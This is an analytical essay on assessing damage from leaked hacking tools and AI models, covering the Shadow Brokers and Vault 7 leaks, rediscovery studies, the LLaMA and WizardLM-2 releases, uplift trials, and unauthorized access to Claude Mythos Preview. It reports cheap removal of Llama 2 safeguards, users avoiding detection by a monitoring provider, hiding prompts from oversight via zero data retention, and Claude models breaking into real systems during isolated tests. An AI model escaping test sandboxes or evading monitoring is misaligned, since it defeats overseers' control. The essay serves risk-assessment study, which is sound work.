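Other hackers were using versions of the NSA's tools before the Shadow Brokers posted anything. Symantec found that Buckeye, a group that other researchers link to China, had used a version of DoublePulsar, an NSA tool that keeps a way into a computer open after a break-in. Buckeye used it against a target in Hong Kong on March 31, 2016, and attacked an educational institution in Belgium an hour later. The Shadow Brokers did not release DoublePulsar until more than a year afterward.

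Buckeye's version was different from the leaked one and seemed to be newer. The group never used the NSA's program for managing the tools, which suggests it had only a few of them. Nobody knows how it got them. Symantec thought Buckeye might have recorded an NSA attack as it crossed a network and rebuilt the tool from the recording. It found less support for a break-in at an NSA server or a leak by an insider.

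*The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021), from Check Point, another security company, reported an even earlier case, in which a Chinese group called APT31 stole and used an NSA tool. According to the company's summary, APT31 copied the tool in 2014, was using its copy by 2015, and continued until March 2017, when Microsoft fixed the flaw it exploited. The American weapons maker Lockheed Martin had reported the copy to Microsoft, so the target may have been American.

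Check Point has evidence that APT31 worked from the NSA's tool rather than finding the same flaw independently. Check Point suggests that APT31 captured the tool during an NSA attack on a Chinese target, during an attack on someone else's network that the Chinese were watching, or by breaking into the NSA's own systems. In the first two cases, the NSA exposed the tool by using it. An AI developer takes a similar risk whenever its model answers a customer, because a rival may use the answers for distillation.

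The April 2017 release therefore meant very different things to different people:

| Who | What they had before the release | What the release could add |
|---|---|---|
| Buckeye | A version of DoublePulsar, with its own tool for getting it onto computers | Little from DoublePulsar, but perhaps a lot from tools it lacked |
| APT31 | A copy of one NSA tool, which Microsoft's March update had just made much less useful | Almost nothing from that tool, though perhaps something from the others |
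| The people behind WannaCry | No known NSA tools | A finished tool for breaking into any Windows computer without the update |

A leak can even reduce the danger from someone who already had the tool, because the targets learn what to defend against. To see how this affects the total, imagine a group of spies who do $20 million of damage a year with a secret tool. After the tool leaks, their targets repair their software and the damage falls to $5 million. Ransomware gangs that had nothing like it go from zero to $300 million. The leak has added

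(5 − 20) + (300 − 0) = $285 million a year.

An assessor needs a separate baseline for each group that matters, and should combine the results only at the end. Someone who looked only at the spies would conclude that the leak had made the world safer. The total damage done with the tool after the leak, $305 million, overstates the leak's effect because it doesn't subtract the $20 million a year that the spies were causing before. With a leaked AI model, a government laboratory that has a strong model of its own may gain almost nothing, while a small fraud gang gains a great deal.

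The evidence about the Chinese groups emerged two and four years after the leak. An assessor working in the summer of 2017 would probably have assumed that they had gained everything from the Shadow Brokers. Eric Chien of Symantec told CBS News he was surprised by how long Buckeye had used the tools "without anyone noticing". Nobody has found the people behind WannaCry using any of the tools before April 2017, but such use can go unnoticed, so it isn't certain that they had none.

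It is also unclear how the leak affected Buckeye. Its known activity stopped in mid-2017, and the United States indicted three alleged members that November. But someone kept using Buckeye's tools until at least September 2018. Buckeye may have passed them to another group or continued with different software.

### The theft the CIA did not notice

The CIA learned that it had lost hacking tools from its Center for Cyber Intelligence when WikiLeaks announced on March 7, 2017, that it had them. The collection became known as Vault 7. A CIA task force finished its report on the loss that October. Part of the report became public in June 2020, when Roll Call (2020) and others reported on a redacted copy that Senator Ron Wyden had obtained. The copy came from the Justice Department after the report had served as evidence in a court case, according to *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity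 Following Damning CIA Report*, published by Wyden's office.

The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had stolen between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data in the spring of 2016, equivalent to between 11.6 million and 2.2 billion pages of text. The upper estimate is about 190 times the lower one, a far wider range than for Snowden's documents.

The range was so wide because the CIA had no records of what people did on the network where its programmers built the tools. The task force admitted to making "educated assumptions" about how much the thief had taken and when. Employees shared administrators' passwords and had indefinite access to old data, and there were no effective controls on copying files to removable drives. The network nevertheless met all the CIA's security requirements at the time.

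The task force also tried to work out which tools WikiLeaks had, which was more useful to the CIA than knowing the number of gigabytes. The task force believed that WikiLeaks had everything from two parts of the network, one for sharing documents and one for storing the programs' source code. It had "moderate confidence" that WikiLeaks did not have the folder containing the final version of every tool, because that folder was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to copy. WikiLeaks had also published older material even though the folder held newer versions that were easier to use.

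The last of these reasons assumes that WikiLeaks would have published the best material it had. WikiLeaks claimed to have released only a small part of its collection, so it might have withheld the final versions. Even if WikiLeaks never had the folder, the thief could have copied it and given it to someone else. The assessment needed separate judgments about what the thief took and what WikiLeaks received.

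The task force wrote in its report that if the thief had given the data to a hostile state and nobody had published it, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It added that this was true of the vast majority of data on the CIA's specialized systems. An agency often learns of a theft because the stolen data is published, so the thefts it knows about are a biased sample. A foreign intelligence service, the thief that worries an agency most, has a strong reason to keep the theft secret. An AI developer can avoid part of this problem by logging how people use the models it hosts, but it needs separate records to tell whether anyone has copied the weights.

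The CIA had also failed to prepare what the task force called "mitigation packages", plans for limiting the damage if its tools leaked. A useful plan might list the flaws each tool relies on and the companies that would have to repair them. An AI developer could similarly decide, before releasing a model, whom it would warn if the model leaked and which software should be repaired first.

The harm that followed is less clear than in the NSA case. By October 2017 WikiLeaks had described 35 tools in detail but had released mostly manuals and limited source code, which gave outsiders much less ready-made capability than EternalBlue did. Schneier's *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools* quotes The Washington Post's report that the leak forced the CIA to shut down some operations and alerted its adversaries to its techniques. The leak also allowed Symantec to connect the CIA to a hacking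 group it had been tracking since 2011, according to Salon's *The CIA's cyber intelligence unit had terrible cybersecurity, inquiry finds* (2020).

Those are serious losses for an intelligence agency, but they are different from an increase in hazard to the public. Identifying the hacking group may have made some computers safer. A damage assessment can reasonably cover both the agency's losses and the public hazard, but it shouldn't add them together.

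### Attacks before and after a flaw becomes public

The NSA case suggests that a few skilled groups use a secret tool quietly until it becomes public, and that attacks then multiply. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) provides some measured evidence for this pattern, using records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security products. The records showed which programs people had downloaded since February 2008, including harmful ones that nobody had recognized at the time.

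The researchers listed harmful files that exploited software flaws that had since become public, then searched the old records for those files. If a file had turned up on someone's computer before the flaw became public, attackers must have already known about the flaw. The researchers found 18 such flaws, including 11 that nobody had previously identified as targets of secret attacks.

These attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before the flaw became public. The shortest lasted 19 days and the longest 30 months. Fifteen of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

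This range is too wide to use as a multiplier for any particular leak, and part of the increase may come from the method. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of the harmful files before disclosure, but antivirus detections of them afterward. Neither count shows whether an attack succeeded, and many attacks probably failed once people could fix the flaw.

The study also covers only people who had installed Symantec's software and agreed to share their data, and such people may be more careful than most. It missed 24 secretly exploited flaws that Symantec's analysts had reported in the same years, often because the attackers kept altering their files. The durations are minimums, since the records began in 2008 and some attacks may have started earlier. The study could not detect flaws that were still secret at the time, and those may have been the best hidden.

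Even so, it is strong evidence that publication brings in many new attackers. The Shadow Brokers also made attacks unusually easy by publishing finished tools, not just a description of a flaw.

### How often other people find the same flaw

The baseline for assessing the damage from a leaked flaw depends partly on whether someone else would soon have found the flaw anyway. Ablon and Bogart had rare access to a private collection of 207 hacking tools and the flaws those tools exploited, covering 2002 to 2016. They called the owner BUSBY to conceal its identity. They checked how often outsiders had found and published the same flaws.

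Outsiders published 0.87 percent of the flaws in the collection in a typical 90-day period, 5.76 percent in a typical year, and about 40 percent over the full 14 years. A tool lasted an average of 6.9 years before its flaw became public, but a quarter lasted a year and a half or less.

The yearly rate and the average life do not fit together well. In estimating the average, Ablon and Bogart assumed that the risk of discovery stays the same from year to year. An average life of 6.9 years would then mean that about 13.5 percent of flaws become public each year:

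1 − e^(−1/6.9) ≈ 0.135

This is more than twice 5.76 percent. One reason is that the average life is based on only 127 tools, excluding those whose status was unknown and those that had stopped working because of an unrelated change to the software. Another is that 5.76 percent is the median of yearly figures that varied widely.

The difference matters when an assessor evaluates several flaws at once. If five flaws leak together, and each had an independent 5.76 percent chance of becoming public within a year without the leak, the chance that at least one would have done so is 26 percent. If the chance for each flaw is 13.5 percent, the combined chance is 52 percent. An honest assessment would use both rates and report the range.

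The larger problem is that RAND measured only how often secret flaws became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that critics of government secrecy worry more about how often a hostile intelligence service finds the same flaw and keeps it secret too. RAND's data don't measure this, and Russian or Chinese intelligence may have known about some of the flaws that RAND counted as unknown. All the data also came from one source.

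Another study used the records of software developers. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, looked at 2,679 serious flaws in four widely used pieces of software and counted those that at least two people or groups had reported separately. The overall figure was 12.7 percent, but it varied a lot between programs:

| Software | Flaws studied | Reported more than once |
|---|---|---|
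| Android, for phones | 352 | 21.9% |
| Firefox, a web browser | 472 | 14.0% |
| Chrome, a web browser | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| OpenSSL, which encrypts web traffic | 57 | 3.5% |

These figures are not yearly rates, so they are not directly comparable with RAND's 5.76 percent. Most people stop reporting a flaw once the developer has fixed it, so the count covers only a short period. It also leaves out discoveries by criminals and spies, who don't report what they find. Herr and colleagues therefore thought their figures were probably too low. The OpenSSL result is based on only two repeated reports. OpenSSL's records list a single discoverer even for Heartbleed, a famous flaw that two teams found within days of each other.

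They also looked at five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers' leak. Someone had already discovered one of them in use, and the developer had fixed it. That gives a rate of 20 percent, but they advised readers to treat it skeptically, since nobody outside the NSA knows how many flaws the agency had or whether these five were typical. Check Point's discovery about APT31 adds another reason for doubt, because a hacker who has the same flaw may have copied it from the NSA instead of finding it independently.

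The rediscovery studies estimate how often other people find a flaw independently. But a rival can also steal, buy or capture it during an attack, as both Chinese groups may have done with the NSA's tools. A baseline that includes only independent discovery will therefore be too low for a capable intelligence service.

### Rediscovery when AI models do the searching

The two rediscovery studies from 2017 describe a time when people did most of the searching for software flaws, with help from automated testing programs. AI models now find serious flaws in well-tested software, and many people use the same few models.

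In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested whether cheap models could find flaws that a more elaborate AI system had already discovered. They took 95 publicly listed flaws credited to the system of AISLE, the security company they work for. They gave ten small or inexpensive models the files containing the flaws, without saying what was wrong, and allowed each model four tries. The best model found 65 of the 95 flaws. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which anyone can download, found 62. Together, the ten models found 85.

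These results don't measure how often a stranger would find the same flaws, because the researchers had pointed the models at the right files, which removes much of the work, and an AI system had originally found all 95 flaws. The type of software also greatly affected the results. The typical model found 81 percent of the flaws in programs written in JavaScript, a common language for websites, but only 31 percent in programs written in C, which include much of the internet's basic software.

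A smaller test produced much lower numbers. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested three models on six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model known for finding such flaws. Each model was given the right files and three attempts at each flaw. Only 6 of the 54 attempts succeeded: five by GPT-5.5, one by Claude, and none by the Chinese model Kimi K2. The Claude result is doubtful because the paper calls the model Claude Opus 4.7 but lists the technical name of a version from May 2025. Six flaws are also too few to establish a general rate, and stronger models have come out since.

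The models also tend to find the same bugs. *PROBE* (2026) ran AI coding agents repeatedly on the same software and compared the bugs they found with those people had found. For GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, the overlap between two runs was typically 6.3 times the overlap with the human findings. A different model had an 87 percent chance of finding a bug that all nine Luna runs had found, and a 5 percent chance of finding one that none of them had. If the models had picked bugs at random within each category, the chance would have been 12 to 17 percent regardless of how many Luna runs had found the bug.

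A single rediscovery rate is therefore a poor guide to flaws that AI finds. If a list of these flaws leaks, any popular model might find some of them within days, so the thief gains little time. Others may be too hard for any public model to find, and the thief would have had little chance of discovering those without the leak.

An assessor can test this directly, which NSA could not do for its cipher machines in 1969. The assessor can run several publicly available models on the same software, many times each, and see which of the leaked flaws they find. The models should have to search the whole program, since an outsider wouldn't know which file to open. An expert giving the models better instructions may still find flaws that this test misses, so the result is a minimum for the baseline. It will also go out of date as soon as someone releases a better model.

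## The LLaMA leak of 2023 and the withdrawn WizardLM-2 of 2024

The leak of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and Microsoft's accidental release of WizardLM-2 in 2024 were very hard to assess because a language model can help with thousands of tasks, most of them harmless, and leaves no reliable mark on the results. A leaked hacking tool is easier to assess because it does one job, so an assessor can look for the attacks it made possible. Both models are now far out of date, but they still matter because the debate over open models in those years led researchers to measure what a model adds to the tools people already have.

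### How LLaMA got out

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion weights. It gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. On March 3, a week after Meta began taking applications, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). Copies soon spread through online AI communities.

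Meta kept offering the model to researchers. It acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but said its approach still balanced responsibility with openness. It also sent copyright complaints to websites that hosted copies or helped people download them.

On June 6, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asking how the company had assessed the risks before releasing LLaMA. They warned of spam, fraud, malware and harassment, and criticized Meta for doing so little to restrict the model. As one example, they said that LLaMA wrote a note in which the sender pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, while ChatGPT refused. This is evidence that LLaMA had weaker safeguards, but a scammer can quickly write such a note without a model. To show that the leak had made fraud worse, the senators needed evidence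 that scammers could now send many more notes, or more convincing ones.

### What people did with LLaMA

Researchers quickly built on LLaMA. A Stanford team trained it to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the team held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed the matter with Meta. According to *WizardLM*, an entry in OSAI Index's catalog of open models, Microsoft and Peking University released the first WizardLM, based on the smallest LLaMA, in April 2023. But university researchers could apply to Meta for the weights, so these projects may not have depended on the leak. Counting every model built on LLaMA would therefore exaggerate the leak's effect.

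When LLaMA leaked, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Nobody has publicly traced a serious crime to the leaked weights. That is weak evidence that no such crimes occurred, because people can't tell from a phishing email which model wrote it. Spammers could also have used BLOOM or GPT-NeoX-20B, open models that anyone could already download.

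On July 18, 2023, Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, to almost anyone who wanted it, including businesses. Its largest version had 70 billion weights. From then on, the leaked LLaMA offered little that people couldn't get legally. The leak therefore gave people without Meta's approval a head start of about four and a half months at most.

This calculation assumes that Meta would have released Llama 2 in the same way if LLaMA had never leaked. If the leak persuaded Meta that it had little left to protect, then some of the effects of Llama 2 are also effects of the leak. Meta already favored open research, so it might well have released Llama 2 anyway, but outsiders can't be sure. An assessor should exclude from the baseline anything the exposure caused.

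### WizardLM-2 and the missed test

WizardLM-2 was a family of three models from a Microsoft research team in Beijing. The release note, dated April 15, 2024, is preserved on another user's copy of the model, Microsoft's *WizardLM 2 8x22B* (2024). It described the largest model as highly competitive with the leading proprietary ones. Microsoft took the models down within hours. According to Android Authority, the team apologized the next day, saying it had not released a model for months and had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing.

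Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* reported that Microsoft's rules required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had downloaded and reposted WizardLM-2 before Microsoft deleted it. Microsoft declined to comment.

OctoAI, a company that rented out access to AI models, put a copy of WizardLM-2 online and had it tested by Vijil, which sells such tests. In OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, the model passed an average of 98.3 percent of the tests in nine categories, such as insults, threats and profanity. Mixtral 8x22B, the model from the French company Mistral that Microsoft had built on, passed 89.5 percent. WizardLM-2 did noticeably worse only on deliberate attempts to provoke it, where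 it passed 48 of 50 tests and Mixtral passed all 50, but two failures are too few to show a real difference.

These results are mildly reassuring about offensive language. They do not show whether WizardLM-2 could help someone break into a computer or make a pathogen, and the test Microsoft missed might not have shown that either. Microsoft does not appear to have published its own results. *Tencent hires WizardLM team, a Microsoft AI group with an odd history* (Wiggers, 2025) reports that the team later left for the Chinese company Tencent.

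The best reason to think the release did little damage is that anyone who downloaded WizardLM-2 could have had a very similar model anyway. Mistral had published Mixtral 8x22B the week before, and it released its own version trained to follow instructions within days of WizardLM-2. Microsoft's team broke an important rule, but the seriousness of a mistake is a poor guide to how much damage it did. Skipping the same test on a model far ahead of anything public would have been no worse a mistake, but it could have done much more damage.

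Models have improved greatly since then, with performance in some areas doubling every eight months, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. If that rate held from LLaMA's leak until December 2026, performance in those areas would have improved nearly fiftyfold. The lack of known harm from LLaMA and WizardLM-2 therefore offers little reassurance that exposing a leading model now would be harmless.

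### The Llama-2 hackathon

Llama 2 came with safeguards, but within two days of its release people had published "uncensored" versions of its smallest model. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, studied what this might mean for biological weapons. They recruited 17 people, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, and asked them to find out how to obtain the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. They chose this virus partly because people today have considerable immunity to it.

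The participants asked two versions of Llama-2-70B their questions side by side. One had its normal safeguards. The other, which the researchers called "Spicy", was based on a version that outside developers had altered to answer everything. Participants had one to three hours, could also search the web, and were supposed to state openly that they wanted to cause harm.

The normal version refused almost every openly malicious request, while the altered one nearly always tried to help. All but one participant found the altered version much more helpful. No participant gathered enough information to obtain the virus, though one came very close. Both versions invented facts and references, which wasted a lot of the participants' time.

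This is good evidence that safeguards in published weights don't last. Removing them cost about $200, compared with roughly $5 million to train the model. But the hackathon can't show how much either version helped beyond what a search engine offers, because every participant had access to both versions and the web.

Suppose nine of the 17 participants found a certain fact. If eight of them would have found it with a search engine alone, the models helped only one person, but if none would have, the models helped all nine. The hackathon would have had the same result in both cases. A control group with the same task and the same few hours, but only the internet, would have revealed the difference.

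Gopal and colleagues accepted that people could find the information elsewhere, but argued that models make it faster and easier to understand, and that future models would do this much better. Both points are plausible, but showing that a model saves time requires a comparison group, just as showing that it provides new information does.

### The marginal-risk approach

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) gave the first systematic answer to this problem in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argued that people should judge an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond closed models, search engines and other existing tools. They proposed six steps:

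1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without the open model.
3. Describe the defenses that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of how much risk the model adds after those defenses.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

To assess how much LLaMA could help with phishing, an assessor would start with a particular kind of criminal and ask how many convincing emails he could already send, and how many of those would get past spam filters. Better writing could help him a lot if he writes poorly in his victims' language, but it may help very little if the filters are what limits him.

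Kapoor and colleagues found that the existing research was not good enough to establish the marginal risk of open models. They judged that, at the time, using open models to find software flaws automatically added little risk, but using them to make fake sexual images of real people added considerably more. Their view of software flaws is now out of date.

The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a similar approach in its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act.

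Comparing each model with what already exists can hide a gradual increase in danger. If each of ten models raises the yearly chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points, assessors could call each increase minor even though the total is a full percentage point. A damage assessment should still measure what one exposure added, but someone also needs to track the total hazard.

### Controlled studies in biology

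Measuring added capability directly requires comparing two similar groups of people, only one of which has the model. RAND ran an early trial of this kind with models from the summer of 2023 and found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans for biological attacks were (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, 2026). Such trials were still rare in July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial for only one of seven major developers, Anthropic. That trial had eight to ten people in each group.

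Larger studies followed, and their results depended heavily on whether people worked on a computer or in a laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners difficult computer-based biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did even better without the beginners, who didn't know how to use them well.

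*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 beginners in a real laboratory over eight weeks. They had to carry out steps that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers had switched off the models' safety filters.

| Study | Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Solving biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate | Baseline |
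| Hong and colleagues | Completing the core laboratory tasks | 4 of 77 people | 5 of 76 people |
| Hong and colleagues | Growing cells, one of those tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |

So few people completed the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have hindered people slightly or helped them a great deal. Both groups found YouTube more useful than any single model, perhaps because laboratory techniques are easier to learn by watching them.

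*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study of only ten people at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Three of the five people with AI completed an experiment with bacteria on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in the AI group's favor would still occur by chance about 26 percent of the time. The UK AI Security Institute found a clearer effect on written instructions. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable procedure for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

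Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, tested one of the company's models before its release. More than 500 people with a little relevant education planned imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Some had only a search engine, some had the model from the start, and others wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

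The experts rated the model's instructions as at least expert-level in 69 percent of the chemical cases, but the model did not improve the chemical plans enough to count as material uplift. Only the radiological plans improved that much. An expert-level answer adds little if people can find an equally useful one online. However, the test for material uplift was strict and required a large improvement in both new and revised plans. The model did improve the practical side of revised chemical plans, so "no material uplift" doesn't mean it had no effect.

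Amazon then gave the model more safety training and updated its content filter, and a second test found no material uplift. That result applies to the hosted model. A thief who copied the weights would not have the filter and could try to undo the training, so after a theft the first test would be the better evidence.

### Controlled studies of hacking

Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND ran a trial for the UK AI Security Institute in which 157 people, half of them with AI chatbots, tried to attack simulated computer systems. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* that almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the success rate by 18 percentage points for beginners and 5 for technical participants. Most of the study's estimates were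 not statistically significant. The chatbots refused some requests from half the people who had them, so the trial may understate how much an unrestricted copy would help attackers.

Four weeks later RAND published *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running its models as agents, on the same challenges. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from instructions that contained no real knowledge of hacking. No one was defending the simulated systems, so real networks would often be harder to attack. Even so, anyone who relied on the May report to assess a leak that summer would have badly underestimated what public AI could already do.

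People with hacking experience also benefit from AI. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 40 people into pairs, mainly by their experience of penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). One member of each pair had an AI agent. In eight hours, those with AI found an average of 15.3 weaknesses and the others found 5.6. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI found weaknesses in the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without it. However, the highest individual score went to someone working without AI.

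The same agent working alone found 22 weaknesses but never got into the internal network. An assessor who tested a leaked model only on its own would miss some of what a skilled person could do with it. In the biology problems, however, people held the models back, so it is safer to test a leaked model both alone and with people. Fifteen of the 20 people with AI also probed systems they had no permission to touch, compared with two people without it, so someone who gains access to a strong agent could cause unintended damage.

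### What the comparison group should have

Internet access alone was a reasonable baseline for most people in early 2023, but it is too low for a model that leaks in 2026, when anyone can use a strong public model. Suppose 10 percent of people can do something dangerous with the internet alone, 25 percent with the best public model, and 30 percent with the leaked one. The leak adds 5 percentage points, but a trial with an internet-only control group would put the increase at 20.

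Anthropic made a more useful comparison in a virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety report, participants scored an average of 0.27 in the control group and 0.68 with Mythos Preview working as an agent. The trial also included the publicly available Claude Opus 4.6, whose users made an average of 6.6 critical errors, compared with 4.3 for users of Mythos Preview. Comparing the two models gives a better estimate of what someone gained from unauthorized access to Mythos Preview than comparing it with the control group, provided that the public version of Opus 4.6 would have answered the same questions.

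## Unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and opened it to a few dozen organizations. A small group of outsiders reportedly started using it the same day. Nobody has reported that the group copied the weights, so unlike LLaMA, the model stayed on servers that can record every request and answer. Anthropic could use such records to learn what the group did, but it has published very little about what it found.

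### Why Anthropic restricted the model

Anthropic believed Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

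Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon, and it wanted maintainers of important software to fix their software first. It therefore gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It had no plans to release the model publicly.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, quotes a test in which Anthropic's models tried to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's next-best model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. This is a good first measure of what an outsider gained, but the baseline should also include other companies' models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which Willison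 notes already had a strong reputation for finding flaws. The gap may also have been smaller for finding flaws than for exploiting them, since Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that some older models could find many of the same bugs, though more slowly.

### What the group and Anthropic said

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made the access public on April 21, relying on documents and one unnamed person. A group that met in a private chat channel about unreleased AI models got in with the help of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group still had access when Bloomberg's story appeared, so the exposure lasted at least two weeks if the source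 was right about when it began.

Anthropic replied that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a contractor's environment. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) gives both sides' claims, which fall under access, use and harm as follows:

| Finding | Claim | Who made it | Evidence described in the press |
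|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A handful of people could use Mythos Preview from April 7 | Bloomberg's source | Screenshots and a live demonstration |
| Access | The group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models | Bloomberg's source | The source's word |
| Access | There was no sign that the activity went beyond the contractor's environment or affected Anthropic's own systems | Anthropic | Anthropic's word |
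| Use | The group used the model regularly, but not for cybersecurity | Bloomberg's source | The source's word |
| Harm | Neither side reported any | – | – |

The live demonstration is strong evidence that the group had access that day, but weaker evidence that it had used the model since April 7. If Anthropic learned when the demonstration took place and what the group typed, it could find that conversation in its logs, identify the account and look up everything else the account had done.

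Anthropic's statement about its own systems concerns how far the intruders got, not whether they did any harm. Someone could use a hosted model to plan an attack on a hospital without affecting the developer's systems.

The group reportedly asked for simple things such as websites and avoided hacking tasks so that Anthropic wouldn't notice it. This selfish motive makes the claim that it avoided hacking more believable. But it is less reassuring than a lack of interest in hacking, because the group might act differently if it thought nobody was watching.

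The group and Anthropic also both had reasons to play down the incident. The group's members could face legal trouble. Anthropic was suing the Defense Department in a dispute over how safely it could control its AI, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. In the Pollard case, investigators checked the spy's account against the government's receipts for classified documents. Nobody has published a similar comparison of the group's account with the logs.

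Anthropic does not appear to have published a final account of the incident. According to VKTR, as of late April the company had not confirmed how the group got in, whether the group's access had been cut off or whether the group had used the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic's May 22 update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) does not mention the incident. It is therefore not publicly known how many people used the model, whether the logs are complete or whether the claim about other unreleased models is true.

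Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, says the company had found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos. This is consistent with the group's claim, but it is a general finding about everyone who used the model, and it depends on what Anthropic was able to see.

### What logs can settle

A complete log of a hosted model would contain every prompt and answer, along with the account, time and network address. Anthropic could use it to check whether the group had asked only for websites, count the accounts involved, and see which other models they had reached and which safeguards were on.

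Even then, the assessor would have to work out who sent each request. The contractor's job was to evaluate Anthropic's models, so its staff may have had good reason to ask for help with hacking. If the group shared an account with them, the assessor would need to separate the two sets of requests by time, network address or writing style.

Some business customers have "zero data retention", an arrangement under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts and answers, so there are no logs of these conversations to review. Anthropic found that one platform serving virologists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude had used a service with this arrangement to hide the virologists' questions. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, reports that Anthropic has since introduced a system that combines zero data retention with automated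 monitoring for misuse. The monitoring can flag misuse as it happens, but an assessor can't later check the deleted conversations for anything it missed.

Investigators can also overlook things in logs that do exist. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns a different problem, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It then ran an automatic filter over about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the filter picked out. This wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

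Finding all four known incidents again was a sensible check, but four is a small number. A search that missed 30 percent of incidents would still have a 24 percent chance (0.7⁴) of finding all four, assuming each was equally easy to find. All four also happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so the search may have been worse at finding other kinds of incidents. Investigators can get a better estimate by planting a few dozen realistic fake conversations in a copy of the logs and counting how many the search finds.

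### What logs cannot settle

A log records what the model sent but not what the recipient did with it. Any list of software flaws that a group member saved could have stayed useful for weeks. By May 22, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws in open-source software to maintainers, and it knew of 75 that they had fixed. The number fixed was probably higher, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Even so, many flaws that Mythos Preview could find in April were probably still open six weeks later.

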